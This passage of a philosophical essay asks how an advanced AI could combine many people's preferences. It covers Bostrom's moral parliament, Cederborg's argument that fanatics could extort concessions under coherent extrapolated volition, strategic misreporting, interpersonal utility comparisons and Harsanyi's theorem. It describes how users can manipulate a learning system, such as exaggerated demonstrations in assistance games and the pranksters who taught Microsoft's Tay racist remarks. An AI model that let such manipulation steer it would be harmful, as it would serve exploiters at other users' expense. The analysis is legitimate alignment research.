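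Chang, who favours excluding malicious and racist preferences, thinks this conflict is avoidable. A theory can give priority to the Pareto condition and apply its principles of fairness only when people's preferences conflict. If the two readers agree that the prude should have the book, nobody needs protection from the arrangement. The resulting rules break some conditions that social choice theorists often impose, but this seems acceptable because the exclusion is there to protect people, and they can waive it.

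### A parliament of theories and a parliament of people

Armstrong is fairly hopeful that people would agree to ignore preferences for others' suffering. He thinks people usually care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's, so a "moral parliament" might negotiate this compromise. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals an advanced AI should have, has argued that one kind of parliament would do nearly the opposite.

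The parliament began as a proposal for one person. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, considers someone who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows their decision. For example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to a cause that utilitarians think especially important.

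In an ordinary vote, the egoist delegates would have no reason to offer even this. Bostrom therefore has the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Delegates for a minority theory then always appear to have some chance of getting their way, so the majority has a reason to make a deal. The parliament actually takes whichever option gets the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

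Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea with an example in which a woman called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. Of her 100 delegates, the 40 who represent the human-welfare theory favour the pie, and the other 60 strongly object to it. Those 60 will offer concessions to stop anyone voting for the pie, and the all-animals delegates will do the same about the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because no delegate strongly objects to it, though few want it most.

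The parliament entered AI through *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for an extremely advanced machine. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it roughly as doing what most people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. The article uses Bostrom's parliament to explain how a minority with strong feelings could prevail over a majority with weak ones. For example, a vegan wouldn't have to seize control of the machine to protect animals, because most people would agree to stop harming them in return for fairly little.

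Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objects that hostile people can use the same influence. In his thought experiment, every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. A tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The delegates believe in the lottery, so even a few votes for the maximum punishment seem to give it some chance of happening.
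2. The fanatics would accept a large chance of a lesser punishment in place of a small chance of the maximum one.
3. Most heretics would also prefer this, because the maximum punishment is so much worse.
4. So the heretics' delegates agree to vote for the lesser punishment, which is the best deal they can get.

Cederborg points out that more hostile people have more bargaining power because they have a worse threat to withdraw. The lesser punishment they settle for can still be appalling, provided the machine can devise a far worse one.

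Yudkowsky accepts the objection. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, he supposes that 1% of people would genuinely like to create a Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, Hell is worth −100. Without a deal, the other 99% face a 99% chance of Heaven and a 1% chance of Hell, which is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them. They would rather have nothing, so the hostile 1% can demand every resource in the world in return for not creating Hell. Yudkowsky considers this a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

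The result is especially perverse because the lottery is imaginary. If there were no deal and the 99% all voted for Heaven, they would win by a huge margin, so they give up everything to avoid a risk they never faced.

The same thing could in principle happen with one person, if one of Kira's theories called for other theories to suffer. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg says that nothing rules this out, but that it would be very surprising to find such a theory in someone trying to settle their moral doubts. Theories disagree about pork, but they have no welfare to attack. Among billions of people, however, some are bound to want to hurt others.

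The argument does depend on how many of the fanatics would still want this after the reflection CEV requires. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would discover a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Some fanatics might change their minds too. But Cederborg's fanatics hold a moral conviction and haven't misread their motives, and the argument about the parliament requires very few of them. With one hostile person in a million, Hell would only have to be about a million times as bad as Heaven is good.

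Removing the imaginary lottery would take away their leverage, but also the majority's reason to compromise. If 51% of people agreed on everything and mildly wanted to hurt the other 49%, they could vote to do it. Cederborg notes that in human politics the risk of civil war would deter a majority that barely cares. But a sufficiently powerful machine could remove that risk. Another proposal is to let the delegates vote only for options that make nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that, with billions of people, every option, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on.

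His own suggestion resembles the exclusions that Armstrong and Harsanyi considered, but it gives the person concerned a say. If a preference is about another person, the machine should count it only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics, and the heretics' delegates would have no reason to agree to any punishment. The exception for well-being worries me less in this case than in milder ones, but it needs care, because a believer who wants to convert a heretic by force, to save his soul, may sincerely care about his welfare.

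Cederborg believes that no machine can both follow this rule and do what a group wants. His example is Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants Dave to stop being that sort of person, and the machine could change him without side effects. Everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has views about autonomy. To do what the group wants, the machine would have to change Dave, but it would leave him alone if it gave him a say over preferences about him.

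The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but real groups do care about autonomy, and many have constitutions that protect people like Dave from the majority. A machine that did what such a group wanted might leave him alone. Cederborg's point still matters, because Dave's protection would last only as long as other people wanted him to have it. Ana doesn't need to protect her want for quiet from her other wants in this way, because if she stops caring about quiet, there is nobody left who would object to losing it.

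### Misreporting

Cederborg's delegates know exactly what everyone wants, so hostility would be a problem even for a machine with perfect information. An actual machine has to ask or watch people, which gives them a chance to mislead it.

Suppose Lee knows that the machine will add up the flatmates' scores. Lee's true scores for A, B and C are 4, 1 and 9, which lead to B, Lee's least favourite flat. If Lee reports 0, 0 and 10 instead, truthfully putting C first but exaggerating how much better it is, the totals become 10 for A, 17 for B and 18 for C. Lee then gets C, which Jo scores 5 points lower than B and Kim scores 4 points lower.

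Ana has no reason to do this. If she reported 0, 0 and 10 for the commute, the machine would choose C when she prefers B. But the flatmates may all use the same trick. If Jo reports 10, 0 and 0, Kim reports 0, 10 and 0, and Lee reports 0, 0 and 10, every flat scores a total of 10 and the reports show only each person's favourite.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a limit on how well a rule can prevent people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Their theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and people may have any preferences among them. Such a rule either makes one person a dictator, who can always get whichever of these options they like best, or lets somebody gain by misreporting in at least one situation. The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise,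 or whether people will notice them.

Gibbard's theorem is in one way more troubling than Arrow's. Ana could escape Arrow's result by saying how much each want matters to her. Gibbard's theorem covers rules that use scores as well as rankings, so the flatmates can't escape it by saying how strong their preferences are, which is what Lee exaggerated.

Each way round the theorem gives up one of its conditions. For example, the flatmates could draw a name from a hat and let that person choose. Nobody would gain by lying, but a flat that all three scored 8 would never win, because it would be nobody's favourite. The delegates in Bostrom's parliament imagine the same lottery, but it gives fanatics leverage when people can bargain rather than simply vote.

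Restricting the range of preferences can also help. If the flatmates were choosing a heating temperature, and each liked a setting less the further it was from their ideal, the machine could pick the middle of the three ideals. Someone who wanted the flat warmer than that couldn't raise the middle value by exaggerating their ideal. Flats A, B and C don't fall on a line in this way, because each is somebody's last choice.

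Another method is to charge people for the effect they have on others. Without Lee, the totals would be 10 for A, 17 for B and 8 for C. Lee's lie switches the result from B to C, which lowers Jo and Kim's combined total by 9 points, so the machine charges Lee the equivalent of 9 points in money. Lee gains only 8 points from the switch, so lying would leave Lee worse off. This works if everyone's points convert into money at a known rate, which is a large assumption if Lee is rich and Jo is not.

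### Robots with several people to serve

AI researchers have studied the same problem in *assistance games*, where a robot tries to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. With one person, the robot and the human share a goal, so the human has every reason to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch, Russell and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. The robot tries to maximise everyone's total reward while each person tries to maximise their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

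In Fickinger and colleagues' main example, people demonstrate what they like by performing a task, and the robot infers a goal from all the demonstrations together. A common method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations, which is easy to exploit. Suppose one flatmate sets the heating to 18 degrees and another wants 22. If the second flatmate honestly sets it to 22, the average is 20, but if they set it to 26, the average is the 22 they want. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the best lie for this family of methods, although some researchers had hoped that doing so would take too much computation in realistic tasks.

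An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, tests this with two simulated people on a small grid with three features they might value. The second person cares about the first two features. Honesty is that person's best strategy when the other person cares only about the first feature, but misleading the robot is better when the other person cares only about the third. This suggests that a person's incentive to lie depends on who else the robot is serving, which the robot can't discover by studying one person at a time.

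Fickinger and colleagues also give the real case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from conversations on Twitter. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples. Its users had found that exaggeration influenced it more than ordinary conversation did, even though Tay was not running a vote.

To remedy this, they propose learning from actions that matter to the people performing them. Someone who sets the heating to 26 degrees to influence a robot still has to sit in the heat. If people care enough about these direct consequences, misleading the robot will never be worthwhile. Smaller consequences help too. In a simple vote with three voters and three options, for a third of the possible preferences, voters can gain by misreporting. This falls to a ninth if voters care as much about the direct consequences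 of a vote as about the result.

The remedy would help less with the flats. If the machine asked each flatmate to spend a trial month in the flat they voted for, flatmates would be reluctant to vote for a second choice just to keep out a worse one. But Lee would happily spend the month in C. The trial would confirm that C is Lee's favourite without showing whether Lee prefers it to B by 8 points or by 1, and the sum depends on that difference.

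Misreporting is easier to prevent in the imaginary parliament. Newberry and Ord remark in a footnote that they could stipulate that the delegates don't misreport, just as they stipulate that the delegates don't know the lottery is fake. That is reasonable when the delegates exist only in one person's reasoning. Newberry and Ord also observe that members of a real parliament would see through the fake lottery, at least over time.

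### Whether a person's impulses misreport too

Someone who thinks the one-person method carries over might reply that Ana isn't reliable about her own wants either. After a night of shouting from next door, she may tell the machine that quiet is all she cares about. An impulse would then have led her to exaggerate one of her wants, much as Lee did.

There is plenty of evidence that people's choices and reports are distorted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that people are swayed by how a question is worded, give losses more weight than gains, and fix on the first number they hear. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that shows how hard it is to correct for such errors. We can't tell from behaviour alone which parts of it reflect someone's preferences and which are mistakes. Even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd possibility that the person is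 trying to get what they want least.

The reply is right that gathering one person's preferences is difficult, but the difficulty is of a different kind. Ana overstates her want for quiet because she had a bad night, and she would do so whether the machine added up scores or counted first places. Lee gives a false report because the machine adds up scores, and would stop if it started charging for that report. The machine can ask Ana again next week or word the question differently, which she would probably welcome, but if it asked Lee again, Lee would repeat the lie.

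The reply is stronger when one person's preferences at different times conflict. Suppose Ana knows that she falls in love with quiet flats at viewings and forgets about the rent. Before the viewing, she tells the machine that cost matters three times as much as it does, hoping to outweigh whatever she says afterwards. This is a strategic misreport. If a person has parts with their own goals, as in Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar's model, those parts might produce others. But Ana can get what she wants more easily by telling the machine about her weakness and asking it to hold her to a budget, whereas Lee's plan would fail if Lee explained it to the machine.

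## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

Suppose Jo, Kim and Lee all answer honestly, and the machine learns exactly how each of them ranks the flats and how large the gaps are. It still can't add up their scores, because a point for Jo may not be worth the same as a point for Lee.

Lee scores flat B at 1, A at 4 and C at 9, which puts A three-eighths of the way from B to C. A machine could test this by checking whether Lee is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with a 3/8 chance of C and a 5/8 chance of B. But scores of 2, 8 and 18 would predict the same reaction to this gamble and every other, so Lee's choices could never show that one set of scores is right and the other wrong. The machine's choice of set still affects the sum, because doubling Lee's scores makes C win instead of B.

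When Ana said that the commute counted double, she gave the machine information about herself. Doubling Lee's row adds no information about Lee, whose preferences stay the same. Jo's and Kim's preferences don't help either, because they are about flats, not about how much flats matter to Lee. Even with complete information about all three people's preferences, the machine could not determine whether to choose B or C.

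The zero point causes less trouble. Adding 100 to each of Lee's scores raises every flat's total by 100, so the ranking doesn't change. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding people's scores requires us to compare their gains and losses, but not how well off they are overall. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires us to compare how well off people are instead. Most everyday comparisons are about gains. Harsanyi's example is someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most.

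The machine may not need an exact measure of how one person's points compare with another's, but even a rough range needs some justification. Moving from C to B gives Jo and Kim 9 points between them and takes 8 from Lee. If Jo's points and Kim's are worth the same, B has the highest total as long as each of Lee's points is worth less than 1.125 of theirs. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a mathematical model of such rough comparisons, in which some pairs of situations have a definite order and others don't.

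### What evidence could settle it?

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no scientific evidence could support comparisons of satisfaction between people. He was criticising a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so moving money from rich to poor must increase total satisfaction. Robbins objected that this takes a principle about one person's choices and applies it across different people.

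If two observers disagree about whether someone prefers bread to some other purchase, they can ask, or watch what the person buys. But asking wouldn't settle whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another gets from £2,000, because both might claim to be the more satisfied. Robbins wrote that examining their bloodstreams "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither person can look into the other's mind to compare.

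Robbins knew that people compare different people's satisfaction all the time, but thought they were relying on a convention. People in Western democracies assume that equal incomes give equal satisfaction to those in similar circumstances. If a visitor insisted that members of a superior caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, Robbins argued, we could call the view hateful but couldn't prove it false.

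Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a comment Robbins published in 1938, in which he described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism". He wanted economists to go on assuming that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and asked them only to admit that the justification for this was "more ethical than scientific". The article uses the comment to correct the common belief that he called such comparisons meaningless. On his view, scoring all three flatmates from 0 to 10 doesn't establish a shared unit, so anyone who adds the scores has made an ethical decision.

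However, it is hard to be sceptical about every comparison. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of a man who donates $5 to provide a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. He surely loses much less than the child can expect to gain. They take it as given that some comparisons like this are true, and ask what could make them true. Similar brain states might provide a common measure if well-being consists of pleasure, but if it consists of getting what one prefers, each person has a separate ranking and nothing obviously connects the rankings.

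### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi hoped to connect the rankings by asking which person's life one would rather live, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Philosophers call the answers *extended preferences*. He reasoned that people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same resources because of their genes, education and experience. If we list those characteristics alongside the resources, the same psychological laws should determine everyone's utility. A single function would then relate these factors to utility for all of us, though we know little about what it is.

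With the flats, the machine could ask Jo to imagine having an even chance of living as Kim or as Lee, and then to choose between B and C. Kim scores B 4 points higher than C, and Lee scores C 8 points higher than B. If Jo picked C, Jo would be judging Lee's gain to be larger than Kim's. The machine could then vary the odds. If Jo became indifferent when the chance of being Kim reached two-thirds, one of Kim's points would be worth the same as one of Lee's, since two-thirds of 4 equals one-third of 8.

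Harsanyi expected people to make significant errors in these judgements, especially about those from very different backgrounds, but argued that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He did think there were limits to what an outsider can judge. For example, someone who has tried and failed to see the appeal of a very esoteric kind of abstract art may have no way of telling whether a group of people who claim to love it are deceiving themselves. But he thought that few moral or political decisions depended on such cases.

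Greaves and Lederman think there is an answer to the obvious objection that Jo can't be Lee, so it makes no sense for Jo to prefer being Lee. On their account, Jo is comparing positions in possible worlds, such as Lee's position in a world where Lee lives in C, rather than impossible worlds in which Jo and Lee are the same person. People can also prefer what they know isn't the case, as someone who is ill would prefer to be well, and it is good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. Greaves and Lederman are more concerned that people will make these comparisons differently. In their example, Olga and Neil disagree about whether an academic's life is better than a banker's. Kim and Lee might likewise disagree with Jo about whose gain was larger.

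A supporter of Harsanyi's method could try to combine these conflicting answers, but the combined ranking may then overrule people's preferences about their own lives. The supporter could instead count one life as better than another only if everyone agrees. In a large population, almost no two lives could then be compared, because one person who sincerely thought education was a curse could block any comparison that depended on it. Finally, the supporter could insist that everyone would agree if fully informed and rational. Greaves and Lederman argue that this becomes circular, since being rational would then include having the correct view about whose life is better, which the method was supposed to explain.

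A companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (Lederman and Greaves, 2017), examines the attempt to combine the answers and finds a problem related to Arrow's theorem. It recommends giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should ignore how people rank a third. Broome had already argued in *Extended preferences* (1998) that anyone who thinks preferences are our only source of information about well-being can't compare different people's well-being at all. He took this as a reason to reject that view of well-being.

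So before combining the three rankings of the flats, the machine would have to combine three views about how much the flats matter to each person, which it doesn't have to do with Ana.

### Treating people alike when nothing distinguishes them

Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, thinks that sceptics ask for too much, because our beliefs about total welfare need to be justified, not infallible. In one of his examples, ten students enter a room one at a time and each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string. We learn only that seven students cut a longer piece of red and three cut a longer piece of blue. It seems reasonable to believe that the red pieces are longer in total. One student may have cut more string than all the others together, but without evidence of this we have no reason to give any one student's comparison extra weight.

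Coakley applies the same principle to welfare. Lee might be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, someone who gets far more from having a preference satisfied than other people do. Without evidence of this, the machine should treat Lee like everyone else.

In the simplest version of the method, an option gains a point each time someone ranks it above another option and loses a point each time someone ranks it below one. Flats A, B and C tie, because each comes first once, second once and last once. Suppose we add a fourth flat, D, which scores −10 for Jo and 5 for both Kim and Lee. D is nobody's favourite, but adding it breaks the tie, since C now gets 3 points, B gets 1, A gets −1 and D gets −3.

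Coakley would not regard this as a fault, because if Lee places more options between C and B, that is some evidence that the gap between them is large. He therefore rejects Arrow's condition about third options. For example, suppose we start out more confident in the claim that A is better than B than in the claim that A is better than C. If we then learn that everyone fares equally well in B and C, we should become equally confident in both claims, but Arrow's condition would forbid that change.

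The result therefore depends heavily on which options the machine considers. Coakley gives the example of a king who could take all of a peasant's property, take three-quarters and spend a week digging turnips, or take half. The king would most like to take everything and least like to dig turnips. The peasant would rather lose half than three-quarters, and three-quarters than everything. If points are counted over these three options, taking everything scores higher than taking three-quarters and digging. Coakley finds this absurd and replies that the evidence should come from an unbiased range of options, not only the ones on offer. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide which range is unbiased.

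Welfare also differs from string in that nobody can check the total, whereas anyone with a tape measure could check the string. Coakley discusses two ways of understanding total welfare. One possibility is that everyone has a definite amount of welfare that we can't observe, so treating people alike is a reasonable guess that may be wrong. The other is that total welfare is simply whatever we would arrive at by combining all the evidence without bias, which leaves nothing further to be wrong about. Coakley says the rule against bias could rest on good scientific method or on equal moral concern for everyone. If it rests on moral concern, his view is closer to Robbins's than it seems.

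### Scaling by statistics

Another approach is to choose the unit by making some statistical feature of everyone's scores the same. The simplest rule equalises the *range*, so that everyone's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

A popular alternative equalises the *variance*, which is the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, so the rule is:

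rescaled score = (score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation

Whichever rule it uses, the machine then adds up the rescaled scores. The table shows the totals when it considers only the original flats, when it also considers D, and when it considers a second flat identical to A.

| Rule | Flats considered | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | A, B, C | 1.375 | 1.625 | 1.600 | B |
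| Equal range | A, B, C, D | 1.375 | 1.850 | 2.200 | C |
| Equal range | A, copy of A, B, C | 1.375 | 1.625 | 1.600 | B |
| Equal variance | A, B, C | −0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | B |
| Equal variance | A, B, C, D | −0.72 | 0.65 | 1.66 | C |
| Equal variance | A, copy of A, B, C | −0.28 | 0.12 | 0.43 | C |

D comes last under both rules, yet adding it changes the winner from B to C because Jo hates it. Under equal range, D widens the range of Jo's scores from 8 to 20, so Jo's preference for B over C shrinks from 0.625 to 0.25, even though Jo cares about the difference between B and C as much as before.

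The copy of A changes the winner only under equal variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong considers it a big worry that distinctions nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, can affect equal variance. He also notes that none of these rules is immune to lying. Lee can no longer get C by exaggerating, but could get A, which Lee prefers to B, by reporting 10, 0 and 9 for A, B and C.

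It isn't obvious why we should equalise the range or the variance. Sen pointed out that it would be just as symmetric to give everyone's worst option 0 and make each person's scores add up to 1. With the three original flats, this gives 0.89 for A, 1.01 for B and 1.10 for C, so C wins.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the choice need not be arbitrary. They mainly discuss how people who are uncertain which moral theory is true can put the theories on one scale, but they apply their argument to comparisons between people as well. They judge a rule by whether it gives every person, or every equally credible theory, an *equal say*.

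They first argue against applying any of these rules separately to each choice. If only two flats are available, each person's favourite gets the same advantage over the other flat, so the machine is just counting how many people prefer each one. This leads to the same cycle Ana ran into when she could only rank. They propose scaling scores over all the choices that might arise, weighted by how probable each choice was to begin with. This also allows a decision to matter more to some people than to others. It is hard to do in practice because nobody knows where flat B falls among all the things that could happen to Jo, but they are looking for a standard of correctness, not a usable procedure.

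Their objection to equal range uses the case of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equal range makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would therefore have to tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale. If people's preferences were scaled the same way, someone who regarded everything as either fine or intolerable would similarly have more influence than others.

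Equal variance reduces this advantage, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two further arguments for it. The first is that a person who is indifferent between all the options doesn't affect which option has the highest total, so we can measure how much say people have by how far they are from indifference. Jo's scores are 10, 7 and 2, and the nearest indifferent person would score all three flats at 6.33, so the differences are 3.67, 0.67 and −4.33. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives a distance of 5.7. Lee's distance is also 5.7, but Kim's is 7.1, so the original scores give Kim too much say. Making these distances equal is the same as making the variances equal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this depends on how we measure distance. If we used only the largest difference, the argument would support equal range.

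The other argument is about voting power. Suppose a person's weight in the sum rises very slightly, and we know nothing about what everyone else wants. The chance that this switches the decision from one option to another is proportional to the gap between that person's scores for the two options, and so is the benefit to the person if it does. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. Equalising it across people means equalising their average squared gap, which is again the same as equalising the variance.

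### The person who wants exactly one thing

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers a powerful machine that scales billions of people's preferences to have equal variance. One of them, Bob, gives the highest possible score to a single outcome and the lowest possible score to all the others. Cederborg argues that the machine would bring about Bob's preferred outcome, even if everyone else thought it the worst possible one.

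This is easy to check if the outcomes are equally probable. With N outcomes, Bob's scores are a single 1 and N − 1 zeros, with a standard deviation of √(N − 1) ÷ N. Dividing by this makes the gap between Bob's outcome and the rest N ÷ √(N − 1), or roughly √N. For someone whose scores are spread evenly, the gap between the best and worst outcomes is only about 3.5, however many outcomes there are.

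With 100 outcomes, Bob's gap is about 10. He could outvote two such people who thought his outcome was the worst, but not three. To outvote eight billion, he would need a gap of about 28 billion, which requires nearly 10²¹ outcomes. Seventy yes-or-no details are enough to distinguish that many. A machine that could rearrange the world would have far more outcomes to choose from, so the argument holds.

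Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't assume that all outcomes are equally probable, but this makes little difference. If Bob's outcome has a small prior probability p, his gap is about 1 ÷ √p. The machine could restrain him by giving his outcome a high probability, but it can't do this for every outcome that somebody like Bob might want, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

The machine could instead group similar outcomes together. If it recognised only 100 kinds of outcome, Bob would be no great threat. Armstrong's worry about irrelevant distinctions gives some support to this, but the distinctions Bob cares about matter to him. Equal range would also stop Bob, since the gap between his best and worst scores would be 1, like everybody else's. But then people who see everything as either fine or intolerable would regain their advantage. Equal variance shifts influence from them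 to people whose scores are mostly bunched together with a few far away, and Bob is the extreme case.

Cederborg accepts that Bob would have a very unusual mind, but the rule also favours less extreme people if they are hard to please, or can get the machine to treat them as if they were. Someone who was satisfied by one outcome in a million, and equally unhappy with all the rest, would have a gap of 1,000 and could outvote nearly 290 people with evenly spread scores.

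Cederborg says that the problem doesn't arise with moral theories, partly because a person deciding what to do considers far fewer options. This is only partly right. If we scale over every choice that might arise, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, a theory that valued only one outcome would also get an enormous gap. The gap would rarely matter, because someone like Sophie could almost never bring about that outcome, whereas a sufficiently powerful machine could bring about Bob's at any time.

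A more important difference is that Sophie can give a bizarre theory so little credence that it hardly affects the sum, but a machine meant to serve everyone can't ignore Bob just because his preferences are bizarre. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. If that is right, equal say is better justified for people than for theories, even though the formula for it goes most badly wrong when applied to people.

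### Comparisons within one life

Ana's wants have arbitrary units too. If the machine scaled her wants for low cost, quiet and a short commute by equal range, adding flat D would change its choice for her from B to C, just as it did for the flatmates. But Ana could correct the machine, because she would still prefer B. She chooses between whole flats, and those choices fix the exchange rates between her wants. Anyone who doubted the rates could use Robbins's test and ask her, or watch what she does. The flatmates can't correct the machine in this way, because they have no joint preference between B and C until they adopt a rule for forming one.

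So comparisons between Ana's wants are better grounded than comparisons between people, not just more familiar. But they are only as good as her choices. When her preferences are circular, or she is torn between two flats, she has no exchange rate between her wants for the machine to discover.

Comparisons between Ana's earlier and later selves are less secure. Suppose that at 25 she loves living above a noisy bar and can sign a thirty-year lease there, but expects to hate the noise by 50. Her decision will show how much she cares at 25 about her older self, but not how much her older self will suffer. At 50 she will remember enjoying the noise, but will judge it by different tastes. Robbins doubted comparisons between people because nobody can introspect on another person's mind, and at 25 Ana can't introspect on her mind at 50 either.

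Pivato treats the two problems together and argues that a model of approximate comparisons fits our intuitions about both other people and our own psychological change. If Ana is confident that thirty years of noise would do her more harm than good, she is probably relying on how older people behave and what they say. Jo could use the same kind of evidence about Lee, and it would be odd to accept it in Ana's case but dismiss it completely in Jo's.

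Ana's preferences at different ages are easier to compare, in one respect, than Kim's and Lee's. Her tastes at 25 are almost the same as her tastes at 26, and Harsanyi pointed out that comparisons are easy between people with the same utility function. A chain of small comparisons could therefore connect her at 25 with her at 50, although small errors might add up along the way. No one has lived through a similar gradual change from being Kim to being Lee.

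## Choosing a rule that combines people

Suppose Jo, Kim and Lee accept the scores in the flat table as a common scale. Their machine still needs a rule for combining them. So far it has mostly added them up. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if a group's ranking meets a few conditions, none of which involves adding, it must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This is the strongest formal support for treating a group like one person with several wants.

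### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the group ranks it higher.

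The axioms rule out gaps and cycles in a ranking. They also require that adding the same chance of some third lottery to two others never reverses their order, and that when one outcome lies between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. The third premise is the Pareto condition, applied before anybody knows how the lottery will turn out. A group that meets all three premises must rank lotteries by a formula of this kind:

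value for the group = (Jo's weight × Jo's utility) + (Kim's weight × Kim's utility) + …

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why utilities are added with an example of dividing fruit between two people, here called Jo and Kim. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Jo is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, so Jo's utility for an apple is 0.6. By the same test, Kim's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the group's scale, a coconut each is worth 0 and a banana each is worth 1. The task is to find the value of giving Jo an apple and Kim a strawberry.

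1. Suppose the group values a banana for one person and a coconut for the other at 0.5, whoever gets the banana.
2. Giving Jo an apple and Kim a coconut is as good for both of them as giving Jo a 60% chance of a banana and Kim a coconut. By the third premise, it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the group. Giving Jo a coconut and Kim a strawberry is likewise worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Jo the apple and Kim the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Jo the apple and Kim a coconut, and tails gives Jo a coconut and Kim the strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the group must rank the tosses equally.
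4. The first toss is worth half of the value we are looking for. The second is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.25. The value is therefore 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55.

The argument depends most on the third step, which not everyone accepts. With the first toss, Jo and Kim fare the same however the coin lands, while with the second, only one of them ever ends up with a coconut. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject this version of the Pareto condition.

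The theorem can also describe one person's wants. A blog post called *Harsanyi's trick* applies it to someone who judges holidays only by their distance and length. The theorem then implies that, with suitable units, the value of a holiday is its distance plus its length. This can't be right for everybody, since a traveller might care less about each extra kilometre, or might enjoy distance only on a long trip. The post traces the result to the harmless-looking convention that the distance of a lottery between two holidays is the average of their distances. Together with the other assumptions, this convention makes a coin toss between staying at home and going 10,000 km exactly as good as going 5,000 km for the same length of time. The post concludes that Harsanyi's argument about people relies on the same trick.

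I find this objection more convincing for holidays than for people. Somebody has to choose how to score a lottery over distances, and kilometres are no more correct than their logarithm. Jo, however, has preferences between lotteries, and these fix the relative sizes of the gaps between Jo's scores. And if Jo and Kim are both indifferent between two lotteries, neither could complain about either one, which is a reason to treat the lotteries as equally good. That reason doesn't apply to Ana's wants. If she enjoys quiet much more when she also has a short commute, she may prefer a coin toss that gives her both or neither to one that gives her exactly one of them, although her chance of getting each is the same in both tosses. The theorem therefore seems to support adding across people better than adding across one person's wants, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the method had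 started with one person and spread to groups.

### The missing weights

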